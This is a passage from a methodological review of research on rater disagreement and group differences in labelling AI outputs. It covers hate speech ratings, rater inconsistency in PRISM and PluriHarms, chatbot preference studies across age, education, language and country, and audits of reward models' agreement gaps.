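Two comments illustrate the difference. In one, the writer swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65 percent of people rated this comment as dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. The other comment described violence against disabled people. Both people and models rated it as violent, but 75 percent of people also rated it as genocidal, compared with one of the nine models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the most serious items more literally than people do,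 but apply the general label "hate speech" to almost any negative language near a mention of a group.

This is the clearest example in either study of a question working differently for two kinds of rater. The adjustments only show how a model treats some items relative to others, so the models may be applying the general label too readily, the genocide item too literally, or both.

Ordinary agreement checks would have missed much of this. The scale Sachdeva and Boudol built from the models' ratings alone ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rank correlation 0.92), and the models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten items. Each step up in an item's answers should take more hatefulness than the last, but the thresholds between the violence item's five answers were out of order, even though the models' agreement on it was fairly high (0.76).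 The human ratings had a similar problem, which led the corpus's designers to reduce the genocide item from five answers to two.

The order of the questions also affected some models' ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, putting the genocide question first, all but a few models became more severe, meaning they were less likely to choose a more hateful answer. The change was significant for four of these models, whose odds of doing so fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. Researchers who compare groups of raters should therefore give everyone the questions in the same order or randomise the order.

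The models also rated comments differently depending on which group they were about. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 showed a significant difference, compared with about 13 expected by chance at the 10 percent threshold. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than the human scale predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. They generally rated comments about gay people as hateful less readily than predicted. For comments about Black people, more capable models tended to give hateful ratings less readily than predicted, and less capable models more readily.

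Sachdeva and Boudol describe these as possible biases in the models, but the scale is based on people's ratings. The 2022 study found that those ratings depend on who gives them, so a different mix of raters could change the result. For example, if the raters were too reluctant to call comments about Muslims hateful, an accurate model would seem too ready to do so.

### Do raters agree with themselves?

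Both hate speech studies rest on the assumption that each rater's answers reflect something stable about that person. Ghafouri and colleagues question this assumption for ratings of chatbots, and with good reason, since research on political surveys shows that people who answer the same question months apart often give quite different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of rater response and illustrate them with 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. In each case, the same person scored identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

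| Type of response | What happens | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but answers anyway | An accurate explanation of a geocaching rule, scored 89 and 15 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or does not read carefully | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
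| Genuine preference | The rater has a real opinion, which may still be unsettled | A response agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. The researchers classed a case as a non-attitude when they could not imagine what preference someone might have about the content, such as a greeting. Unsurprisingly, they put all 18 cases with greetings and similar exchanges in that category.

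It is also hard to say how common such inconsistency is. Ghafouri and colleagues report that scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 (20 percent) of 683 pairs of near-identical prompts in PRISM. But in more than half of the 136 pairs, the responses were not identical, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently. The 44 cases avoid this problem, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so a rate can't be calculated from them. An appendix gives a much higher figure for similar prompts in PRISM, 55 percent of about 44,000 pairs, without explaining the difference.

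The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains scores from 100 people for how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts. A rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points 36 percent of the time. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points 17 percent of the time. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

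These prompts may not be equivalent. Raters gave the first reactor prompt an average of 80 and the second 65, which suggests that many saw a difference. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. Raters scored that prompt at least 15 points lower than the milder one 8 percent of the time, which is harder to explain as a reasonable judgement. Only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which prompts were worse, and seven pairs are a small basis for conclusions about preference data in general.

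### What happens when researchers remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority's decision about whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. This could matter a great deal for a developer who trains a model on majority labels. The figure does not come from repeated prompts, however. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

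inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected for the same number of that rater's prompts, chosen at random.

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a question about how a school records grades and 80 to a request for pupils' personal details. In the analysis of similar prompts, the researchers treat a large difference in this direction as correct. If both prompts belong to the privacy theme, the same difference raises the rater's inconsistency score. Some of the raters they removed may therefore have been scoring each prompt by how harmful it was.

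Raters with below-average inconsistency gave harm scores 13 points higher than the others, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings too permissive. The result could instead mean that people who judge a whole theme to be dangerous give higher scores than people who distinguish between requests. The difference is also between the two halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much, though the abstract gives more than 13 points as the effect of filtering.

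To count reversals, Ghafouri and colleagues drew panels of five raters and took the majority decision. According to an appendix, keeping only the more consistent half of the raters reversed the decision on 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The appendix does not report the total number of prompts or how many decisions would change if half of the raters were removed at random. The experiment shows that majority labels can depend on who is on a small panel, but it is weak evidence that the filtered labels are better. The researchers say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

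They also checked whether inconsistent raters had anything in common. A model with 14 characteristics, including race, gender, age, education, income and politics, explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms raters. A typical ratio was about 0.87, and one step up in education changed the ratio by 0.008, with a standard error of 0.009. None of the characteristics was significant at the 5 percent level. Raters differed little on this measure, and the theme of the prompts accounted for much more of the variation. Developers could hardly use these characteristics to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

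### Why consistency checks miss a different reading

These results do not mean that groups of raters read questions alike. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks of whether a rater answers similarly when an item is repeated, when its wording changes, when the order changes, and when other items concern the same value. Each check compares a rater's answers with that rater's other answers.

Ana and Tomas could both pass all four if they read "helpful" differently but each kept to one reading. Changing the question to "Which response assists the user better?" would not help, because each could keep the same reading. Under the taxonomy, both would seem to have genuine preferences, and they do, but about different constructs.

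Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend DIF analysis or interviews to learn how raters understand a question, but they did not run a DIF analysis themselves. Their advice to developers includes DIF tests only in the most expensive of three levels of checking, which adds at least 50 percent to the cost of collecting labels. Simple repeats add 5 to 10 percent. A developer who can afford only repeats, and gives more weight to consistent raters, could make the problem worse by increasing the influence of people who consistently answer the wrong question.

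The paper also discusses several objections, including that developers don't need a taxonomy because a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for each rater could absorb the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four types need different remedies. A developer should discard an answer from someone with no opinion, but a rater who chooses one response in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that is still worth learning from. The reply is fair because a statistical term can describe a pattern in the labels without showing what caused it.

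Another objection is that the raters were just inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistency also occurs among people who pass attention checks, but they give no figures for this group. They respond more cautiously to the objection that inconsistency averages out over many labels, arguing that systematic errors may not but accepting that the effect on trained models is an open question. They also concede that full checks are expensive and that human preference labels may become less important as developers find other ways to train models.

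### Inconsistent raters and differences between groups

Two groups can differ in their average ratings and still be equally consistent. Race can therefore predict how people rate comments, as in the hate speech findings, while barely predicting how inconsistent they are, as in the inconsistency findings. Suppose two groups score a prompt for harmfulness, with averages of 60 and 50, and each person's score varies by about 20 points from one occasion to the next. Group membership then does not predict how inconsistent a rater is. But with 100 raters in each group, the random error in each average is only about 2 points, so the 10-point gap is easy to detect.

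Repeated judgements can still help researchers interpret a difference between groups. If second-language speakers choose the accurate response about the debt 55 percent of the time, each of them might be nearly indifferent and choose it 55 percent of the time, or 55 percent of them might always choose it and the rest never. A reward model trained on pooled labels would learn the same score difference, about 0.2, in both cases. If the raters judged the pair again, they would repeat their first choice about half the time in the first case and every time in the second.

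## Preference studies: how choices between AI responses differ by group

Two groups of people may prefer different chatbots because they judge responses differently or because they ask about different things. How researchers collect the labels determines whether they can tell these causes apart. In some studies, raters choose between responses to their own prompts, so each group judges different pairs, while in others every group judges the same pairs.

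Suppose everyone prefers chatbot A to chatbot B in 60 percent of conversations about health and 40 percent of conversations about technology. If 70 percent of older people's conversations are about health and 30 percent are about technology, and the proportions are reversed for younger people, older people will choose A 54 percent of the time and younger people 46 percent. The groups have the same preferences on each topic, but an analysis that ignores topic would show an age gap of eight percentage points.

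### HUMAINE: conversations on the rater's own topic

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) present HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain judged 28 chatbots. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous chatbots side by side for at least three turns. The participant then chose a winner or declared a tie on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and trust and safety, as well as overall.

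The researchers analysed these choices with a Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. It starts from chatbot A's advantage over chatbot B in the eyes of a particular rater:

advantage = (skill of A − skill of B) + (1/√3) × (group adjustment of A − group adjustment of B).

A chatbot's group adjustment is the sum of three numbers, one each for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances of the three outcomes are then proportional to

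A wins: e^(advantage), tie: ν, B wins: e^(−advantage),

where a larger ν means more ties. With an advantage of 0.2 and ν = 0.22, A wins 54 percent of the time, B wins 36 percent, and 10 percent are ties. If the rater's groups have an adjustment 0.4 higher for A than for B, the advantage rises to 0.43 and A wins 64 percent of the time. The model is hierarchical, which means that it estimates from the data how much the groups on each axis typically differ, and pulls poorly supported adjustments towards zero.

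Rankings varied most by age. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Some movement is expected by chance, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable. But chance is unlikely to explain why age produced the largest shifts, because there were fewer age groups than ethnic or political groups, so they were generally larger.

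Older participants also declared a tie for overall winner more often, 12.5 percent of the time against 9.7 percent in the youngest group. On task performance, ties rose from 32 percent in the youngest group to 39 percent in the oldest, while on communication style they stayed between 17 and 20 percent at every age. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger users have clearer expectations of what a chatbot should be able to do. Older people may instead have asked questions that both chatbots handled equally well. The statistical model can't distinguish between these explanations, because it uses the same ν for all groups and has no term for how consistently a group chooses.

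It also has no term for the topic, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for task complexity. The age differences are therefore evidence of impact but not of DIF. They could come from what people asked, how they judged the answers, or both. GPT-4.1 sorted the conversations by subject and difficulty, and the released data include such classifications, so other researchers could compare age groups within a topic. That would be a better comparison, though two people who ask about health may still ask very different questions.

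The distinction matters less for the researchers' purpose, because someone who wants to know which chatbot older people will like can use the age rankings whatever the cause. But a developer who trains a reward model on the labels needs to know the cause, because the model will apply what it learns from older people's choices to everyone's prompts.

All three researchers work for Prolific, the platform that recruited the participants. Prolific supplies demographically varied samples, so it stands to benefit from their conclusion that chatbot evaluations need them. An independent analysis would therefore be useful, and the public dataset makes one possible. It could not easily cover education or language, however, because Petrova and colleagues sampled and modelled only age, ethnicity and politics. They list education among the characteristics to add in future work.

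### How PRISM was collected

PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found that people scored identical responses differently, also consists of raters' own conversations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that matched the census in Britain and the United States. Participants answered a survey about their background, their experience with chatbots and how they wanted chatbots to behave, then held conversations and rated the responses. A pseudonymous code links each rating to the person's survey answers. Developers discard this information when they pool labels.

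The PRISM researchers sought out controversial topics and gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good. The ratings therefore measure what the participants wanted. If groups rate responses differently because they want different things, that difference is DIF only if a developer uses the ratings to measure how good a response is for any user.

The groups in PRISM also saw different responses, partly because they wrote different prompts and partly because their first choices affected what they saw later. The first-turn responses came from a pool of 21 language models, while later responses came from the model the participant had preferred in the first turn. If older people tend to prefer a wordy model at the start, they will choose between wordy responses for the rest of the conversation. A researcher comparing groups on PRISM should therefore use only the first turn, and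 still has to account for differences in topic.

*PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a competing dataset from several countries, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and lacking diversity in values. For the second criticism it cites the researchers who built another dataset, Community Alignment, but they mainly criticise PRISM's responses, not its raters.

### Two explanations of the same COVID-19 claim

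In the second kind of study, raters from different groups judge the same material. For *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) collected articles in which professional fact-checkers rebutted false claims about COVID-19, and had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write articles about the same claims. They assembled 167 pairs, each with one human-written and one AI-written article of similar length (about 350 and 330 words on average).

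Ninety-nine Americans each judged five pairs drawn at random from this pool, in random order and without knowing that AI was involved. They used a seven-point scale to say which article was clearer, which gave all the necessary information and which was more persuasive. About 62 percent of the answers to each question favoured the AI-written article.

To compare groups, the researchers used a cumulative link mixed model. Like logistic regression, it adds up terms to predict log-odds, in this case the log-odds of answering above a given point on the scale:

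log-odds = rater's characteristics + differences in style + term for the rater + term for the pair − threshold.

The rater term accounts for people who favour AI-written articles in general, and the pair term accounts for pairs in which the AI-written article is unusually good or bad. The pair term and the random assignment together serve roughly the same purpose as matching test-takers on ability in an exam. If one group still favours AI-written articles more than another, the difference is unlikely to come from which pairs each group saw.

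The researchers found no significant effect of education on any of the three questions:

| Question | Odds ratio for education | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer language | 1.15 | 0.94 to 1.41 |
| Necessary information | 1.12 | 0.91 to 1.37 |
| More persuasive | 1.17 | 0.95 to 1.43 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that more educated participants favoured the AI-written article more. These intervals are too wide to rule out an effect of education. If the ratio applies to each step between the survey's four levels of education, the effect compounds over three steps. For a pair where someone with no more than a high school education had a 50 percent chance of leaning towards the AI-written article on clarity, a comparable person with a master's degree would have a 60 percent chance, with an interval from 45 to 74 percent. Only 13 participants had no education beyond high school, and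 together they gave 65 answers to each question.

The estimates do all point in the direction expected from Tomas's case. The AI-written articles were harder to read by standard readability formulas, so less educated readers might have liked them less. But the same people answered all three questions about the same pairs, so the agreement between the estimates adds little evidence. The data support Zhou and colleagues' statement that education was not a significant factor, but not their statement that more educated participants were more likely to find the AI-written articles clearer.

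Men had about 1.5 times women's odds of giving an answer more favourable to the AI-written article, both on clarity and on necessary information. On clarity, Black and white participants each had about twice the odds of the comparison group, but that group appears to be the seven Asian participants. Black and white participants barely differed from each other. Of the 81 estimates in the three models, nine were significant at the 5 percent level, and about four would be expected to be significant if none of the effects were real. The gender difference is worth following up but is far from established.

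Of the studies that compare groups' choices between texts, this one is closest to a DIF test. If "clearer" describes a property of the article, men and women judging equivalent pairs should give the same answers, and a real gap between them would be uniform DIF. But if it means "clearer to me", the two groups could answer differently and both be accurate.

The test also measures only a general liking for AI-written articles. The models include terms for education and for readability, but no interaction between the two. Without that term, a researcher cannot tell whether less educated readers give more weight to easy wording, or whether Tomas and Ana treat readability differently.

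Comparing groups also cannot reveal mistakes the groups share, such as trusting false citations. Participants praised the AI-written articles for citing reputable sources. Zhou and colleagues warn that such citations can be wrong or invented, but they did not check the articles' accuracy.

### The same responses in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran a much larger study with shared material. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample was nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to their mother, and chose one of four responses to each. One response was a language model's default answer. Of the other three, two reflected opposite values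 and the third balanced them.

Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. The researchers gave each choice a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant dimension and averaged each person's scores.

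Indian and French participants did not choose very differently, even though these two dimensions are known for separating countries. People within each country varied widely, but the researchers report that the dimensions did not account for significant variation between countries. Small samples probably don't explain this. Each person saw a third of the prompts, so about 1,000 people per country judged each set of responses, enough to detect a ten-point gap between two countries on a single set.

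The result still leaves room for DIF. Professional translators put the prompts and responses into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and a translation can make a response sound more religious or more formal than the original. If a Hindi version sounded less traditional than its English source, Indian participants might choose it as often as Americans chose the original, even if the two groups had different values. Averaging over many prompts can also hide gaps in opposite directions, because they cancel out. To test for DIF, researchers would compare the countries on each set separately, using as anchors some sets they trust to mean the same thing in every language.

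Nor would a difference between countries automatically have been DIF, because the survey, like PRISM, recorded what people themselves preferred.

### When the responses are too alike

The same paper gives a reason to distrust preference studies that find no difference between groups. If one group gives more weight to a feature, this has no effect on its choices when the responses do not differ in that feature. For example, when a user writes to a chatbot about losing someone they loved, one group of raters would like the reply to mention their faith, and another would prefer a secular reply. If a developer samples four replies and all are secular, the two groups may well make the same choices.

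Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that sets of responses from the same language model often leave out some values. They sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which values the responses expressed. On average, only 15 percent of the sets contained a response with traditional values, and 30 percent contained one that emphasised security. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' classification of test responses 80 to 91 percent of the time, which is accurate enough to detect differences of this size.

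The problem is probably less serious for length or difficulty, which vary a good deal between ordinary responses. For religious and political values, though, finding no group difference in a standard preference dataset is weak evidence that the groups judge alike.

### Datasets that could support a DIF test

The researchers then collected Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between responses that a model had written to be different from one another. Their comparison with two earlier datasets shows how much the raw material has changed:

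| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Shows which rater gave each label | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Nobody can run a DIF test on the first dataset, because it does not show who gave which label. Most of its labels also came from just 28 people, too few to represent any group. PRISM identifies its raters, but only one person rated the responses to each prompt. Community Alignment can support a DIF test because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. For 44 percent of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice in writing. These explanations could help researchers distinguish raters who interpret a question differently from raters who have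 different values.

Pay could confound a comparison of education groups in the dataset, because raters earned between 28 and 90 dollars an hour depending on their education and country. If better-paid raters took more care, graduates would choose more consistently for that reason alone.

Researchers can also lose the advantage of shared prompts when they select data. To compare its own dataset with Community Alignment, PLURAL kept only the prompts that raters had written themselves, because those raters were asked to raise something important to them. This is sensible for studying values in particular countries, but it brings back the differences in topic. A gap between Indian and Brazilian raters in the selected data would therefore be impact and not necessarily DIF.

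In MultiPref, one of the two datasets in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied disagreement, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs. Their agreement was low (a weighted kappa of 0.27). The researchers named differences in complexity as a cause of disagreement in 10 percent of the cases they examined. In one pair, the user had asked what "Schrödinger's cat" meant. One response brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other stayed closer to everyday language. A physicist and a school leaver might disagree about which is more helpful, but the analysis cannot show whether expertise or education explains the disagreement because it did not compare groups of raters.

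DICES-350 comes closest to having everyone judge the same material. It contains 36,050 ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 104 people. Almost everyone rated almost every conversation, so groups are very well matched on the conversations they judged. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether a conversation was safe, so these are ratings, not preference labels. The main weakness is the small number of raters. Dividing them into three levels of education leaves only about 35 per group, however many ratings each person gives.

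### Education and language

Evidence about education is limited, even in studies that record raters' education. Apart from the COVID-19 study, most of it comes from ratings of single texts. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had three language models label social media comments and emails, then checked how often the models agreed with individual human raters. The models agreed less with college-educated raters than with others about how offensive comments were, but tended to agree more with them about how polite emails were.

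The models may agree with one group more often than another because the groups rate the texts differently, or because one group rates them less consistently. The differences were small, and the change of direction is evidence against any general rule about how educated people judge texts. The amount of disagreement about a text was a far better predictor of a model's agreement with a rater than the rater's gender, race or education. It was bound to be a strong predictor, because a single label cannot agree with most raters when they are split. Brown and colleagues did not match groups on a construct such as offensiveness, so the education differences do not show DIF.

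These studies don't show how native and second-language English speakers would differ in judging the same English responses. Zhou and colleagues required participants to be able to read English, but their statistical models have no term for whether it was their first language, and neither does HUMAINE's model. In the five-country survey, language changes together with country, so a difference between French and Brazilian participants could come from the translation, reading habits or national culture.

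The survey in India used both Hindi and English, so researchers could partly address the problem by comparing Indians who read different versions, which would hold the country constant. But those who read it in English may also be more educated and more urban than those who read it in Hindi, and researchers would have to adjust for that.

A stronger design would randomly assign bilingual raters to judge a pair in one language or the other. The groups would then be alike, on average, in education, values and everything else except the language they read. If raters chose the easier response more often in their second language, reading effort would be the likely cause, provided the translations were equally good. Researchers could check the translations by including raters with the opposite first language. A poor Hindi translation would shift both kinds of rater in the same direction, whereas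 reading effort would shift them in opposite directions.

### Groups explain little about individuals

A serious objection to looking for DIF by education or language at all is that a person's demographic group predicts very little about how they will judge a text. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for this in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. The safety ratings came from DICES-350. They then trained a language model, with the same kind of output layer as a reward model, to predict each person's rating from the text and information about the person.

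The first test used new texts rated by people whose other ratings were in the model's training data. Adding each person's age, gender, race and education to the text improved the model's predictions, but adding an arbitrary code for each person improved them much more. With the code included, the demographic information added nothing. The second test used people who were not in the training data. For them the code was useless, as expected, and the demographic information made almost no difference.

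To find out why the information had seemed to help at first, the researchers compared raters with common and rare profiles. Predictions improved for raters with a unique combination of characteristics, but not consistently for those with a common one. The model had apparently used rare profiles to identify individuals, learning, for example, how one 62-year-old woman with a doctorate rates comments but nothing general about older women or people with doctorates.

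This is strong evidence against using a rater's demographics as a substitute for the rater's own labels. The researchers trained each version of the model 30 times, and a smaller check with a second language model gave the same pattern. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) also conclude from recent work that people's past judgements or stated values predict their ratings better than demographic labels do. However, Orlikowski and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic information improved predictions and individual codes made them worse.

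The finding only partly applies to preference labels, because the raters scored single texts. Giving a model a code for each rater lets it learn how harsh that rater is overall. This harshness cancels out when a rater chooses between two responses, so part of what made individuals so much more predictable than groups would disappear. The raters were also all American, and the data did not include their first language.

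A characteristic can be nearly useless for predicting individuals' choices and still mark a real difference between groups. In the earlier example, native speakers choose the longer response 60 percent of the time and second-language speakers 50 percent, with equal numbers of each. A researcher who knows nothing about the raters does best by always predicting the longer response, and is right 55 percent of the time. A researcher who knows each rater's group is right 60 percent of the time for native speakers and 50 percent for second-language speakers, which is still 55 percent overall. Group membership accounts for only 1 percent of the variation in choices.

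Orlikowski and colleagues similarly scored their model by how well it predicted each person's exact answer. Their result makes large, consistent differences between demographic groups unlikely for the texts they studied. It does not rule out gaps of the size in this example, or larger ones that appear only on certain material, such as the gap between Black and white raters on comments about Black people. Either kind could change the pooled choice rate that a reward model learns from.

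## Audits of trained reward models

Developers often don't document who labelled their training data, but many publish the finished reward model, so outside researchers can audit how it scores responses. Some audits compare the model's rankings with the choices of different groups of raters. Others score texts or opinions that researchers associate with each group, often without using any raters. Neither kind formally tests for DIF, because neither matches the groups on how far apart two responses are in quality.

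### What PRISM participants said they wanted

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, audited reward models against the people in PRISM. Li and colleagues first examined a survey in which participants, before their conversations, had scored from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that a chatbot have qualities such as factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. They tested nine such scores for differences by nine characteristics, including age, religion, education and English proficiency. Of the 81 tests, 39 were significant at the 5 percent level, where chance would produce about four. The differences were most pronounced by religion, location and ethnicity.

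Education and English proficiency mattered much less. Education groups differed significantly on three of the nine scores (values, personalisation and "other"), and English proficiency groups on two (factuality and safety). None of these five results meets a cautious significance threshold for nine tests, about 0.0056. Participants also indicated why they preferred the response they chose. In these answers, education groups differed on four of seven qualities, most clearly on safety (p = 0.002), while English proficiency groups did not differ on any.

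These answers are about what people value in general, so they cannot show whether two groups would judge the same response differently. The importance people gave to helpfulness did not differ significantly by education (p = 0.08) or English proficiency (p = 0.61), but two people could both give helpfulness a score of 100 and mean different things by it.

The scores also depend on how people use a 100-point scale. Black participants gave more importance to creativity, diversity and personalisation than others did, which Li and colleagues suggest may reflect cultural traditions. They also gave the chatbots' responses higher scores, averaging 70 compared with 65 for white participants. Some of the difference in importance may therefore come from a general habit of giving high scores.

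### The agreement gap

Li and colleagues then compared the participants' choices with the rankings of nine public reward models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They turned each participant's scores into pairs, so that four scored responses gave six pairs. For each group they calculated

agreement = pairs that the model and the rater rank the same way / all pairs from that group.

The agreement gap is the difference between a model's highest and lowest rates of agreement across groups. If a model agrees with three groups on 64, 62 and 57 percent of their pairs, the gap is seven percentage points.

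| Characteristic | Agreement gap across the nine models (points) | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reward models generally treat groups unfairly, especially groups defined by location, ethnicity and religion. They suggest this may be because companies recruit many raters from a few regions, whereas raters are spread more evenly across levels of education. This is a guess, since they did not know who had labelled the training data.

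The definition could distort the results when raters give tied scores. If a rater gives two responses the same score, the formula counts this as a preference for whichever response is listed second. The model will agree with these labels about half the time by chance, so a group that gives many tied scores will appear to have low agreement.

### Why small groups widen the gap

Random error tends to widen the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest measured agreement, even if the model's true agreement is the same for all groups. The smallest groups have the most random error, so they are the most likely to end up at the top or bottom.

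Some of the groups in PRISM are tiny. Only five participants described their English as basic, and only three had left school before finishing primary education. The five with basic English had 93 exchanges with the chatbots, which yield roughly 200 pairs. If a model's true agreement with every group were 60 percent, the standard error for this group would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. For the 820 native speakers it would be about 0.3 points.

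A rough calculation of this kind for all the groups suggests that random error alone would produce an average gap of about 5 points by education and 3.5 points by English proficiency. The actual gaps, averaged over the nine models, were 4.4 points by education and 7.7 points by English proficiency. The education gaps are therefore no larger than expected if the models agreed equally well with every education group.

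The English proficiency gaps look more substantial, but the calculation assumes that all pairs are independent. The five people with basic English gave about 40 pairs each, and choices by the same person tend to be correlated. If that correlation were 0.05, random error would produce an average gap of about 6 points, so a gap of 7.7 would be unremarkable. It might only mean that these five people's tastes happened to differ from the models' rankings.

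The p-values take account of group size, so a larger gap can have a much higher p-value. GRM-Llama3.2-3B had an education gap of 5.7 points with a p-value of 0.77, while RM-Mistral-7B had a gap of 3.5 points with a p-value of 0.002. The significant result for RM-Mistral-7B probably comes from a modest difference between large groups, though the size of the gap may still depend on a very small group. The significance tests also treat a person's choices as independent, which makes the p-values too low.

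Religion has the widest gaps and several of the smallest groups, including three Sikhs, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions. Li and colleagues excluded the only participant from Oceania because one person is too few for a reliable test, but they kept these small religious groups. A better measure would compare only groups above a minimum size, or report each group's agreement with a margin of error that accounts for repeated choices by the same person.

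### Different prompts and careless choices

A reward model can have a real gap in agreement between groups even if the model and all the groups rate responses the same way. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and some pairs of responses are easier to rank than others. Suppose a model agrees with everyone on 80 percent of clear pairs and 55 percent of close ones. If 60 percent of one group's pairs are clear and 40 percent of another's are, the model's agreement will be 70 percent with the first group and 65 percent with the second.

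The groups used the chatbots differently. PRISM participants could talk about anything or follow a prompt to discuss values or a controversial topic. Free conversation made up 58 percent of exchanges for participants with basic English, compared with 40 percent for native speakers. It made up 79 percent for the three people who had not finished primary school.

Careless choices have a similar effect. If a group chooses at random in a share e of its comparisons, then

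observed agreement = (1 − e) × agreement on careful choices + e × 0.5.

If a reward model agrees with 65 percent of a group's careful choices, but the group chooses at random one time in five, the observed agreement will be 62 percent. Someone with basic English may find it harder to compare two long responses, and the model would then seem to represent that person's preferences poorly. Li and colleagues' measure does not correct for this.

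### Values that come from the base model

An agreement gap might not come from the preference labels, even when the pairs are the same and the raters are equally careful. Christian and colleagues trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on identical labels, and the models ended up with different values. The researchers also looked for this difference in the underlying language models. They asked for "the greatest thing ever" and similar things in one word, and examined the probability each language model assigned to various answers.

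The Llama and Gemma models showed the same contrast, with Llama giving relatively more probability to words about achievement and Gemma to words about relationships. This was true of both the versions trained to follow instructions and the earlier versions trained only to predict text, so the difference existed before the developers had trained on any preference labels.

Christian and colleagues also compared the models by calculating an implicit reward for each word,

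implicit reward = ln(probability under Llama / probability under Gemma).

In an idealised version of training, a model's probability for each word is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(β × score). Under that assumption, the logarithm of the ratio of a word's probability under the Llama model to its probability under the Gemma model is the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, up to a constant and a scale factor. Very unlikely words can produce extreme values, so the researchers multiplied the logarithm by the word's average probability under the two models. In all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, "Freedom" had a higher implicit reward than "Love", and the difference generally grew with model size.

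The reward models differed on other moral vocabulary too. For positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness relatively high, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. The pattern was less clear for negative questions, such as "the worst thing ever". Christian and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues (2026), who tracked how language models trade off values during training on human feedback. They likewise found that the gap between base models was largest at the start and never fully closed.

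None of this work compared groups of raters, but it suggests how an agreement gap between groups could arise from something other than their labels. Suppose one group prefers advice that stresses independence and another prefers advice that stresses family. A Llama-based reward model might agree more often with the first group even if both supplied equal numbers of labels.

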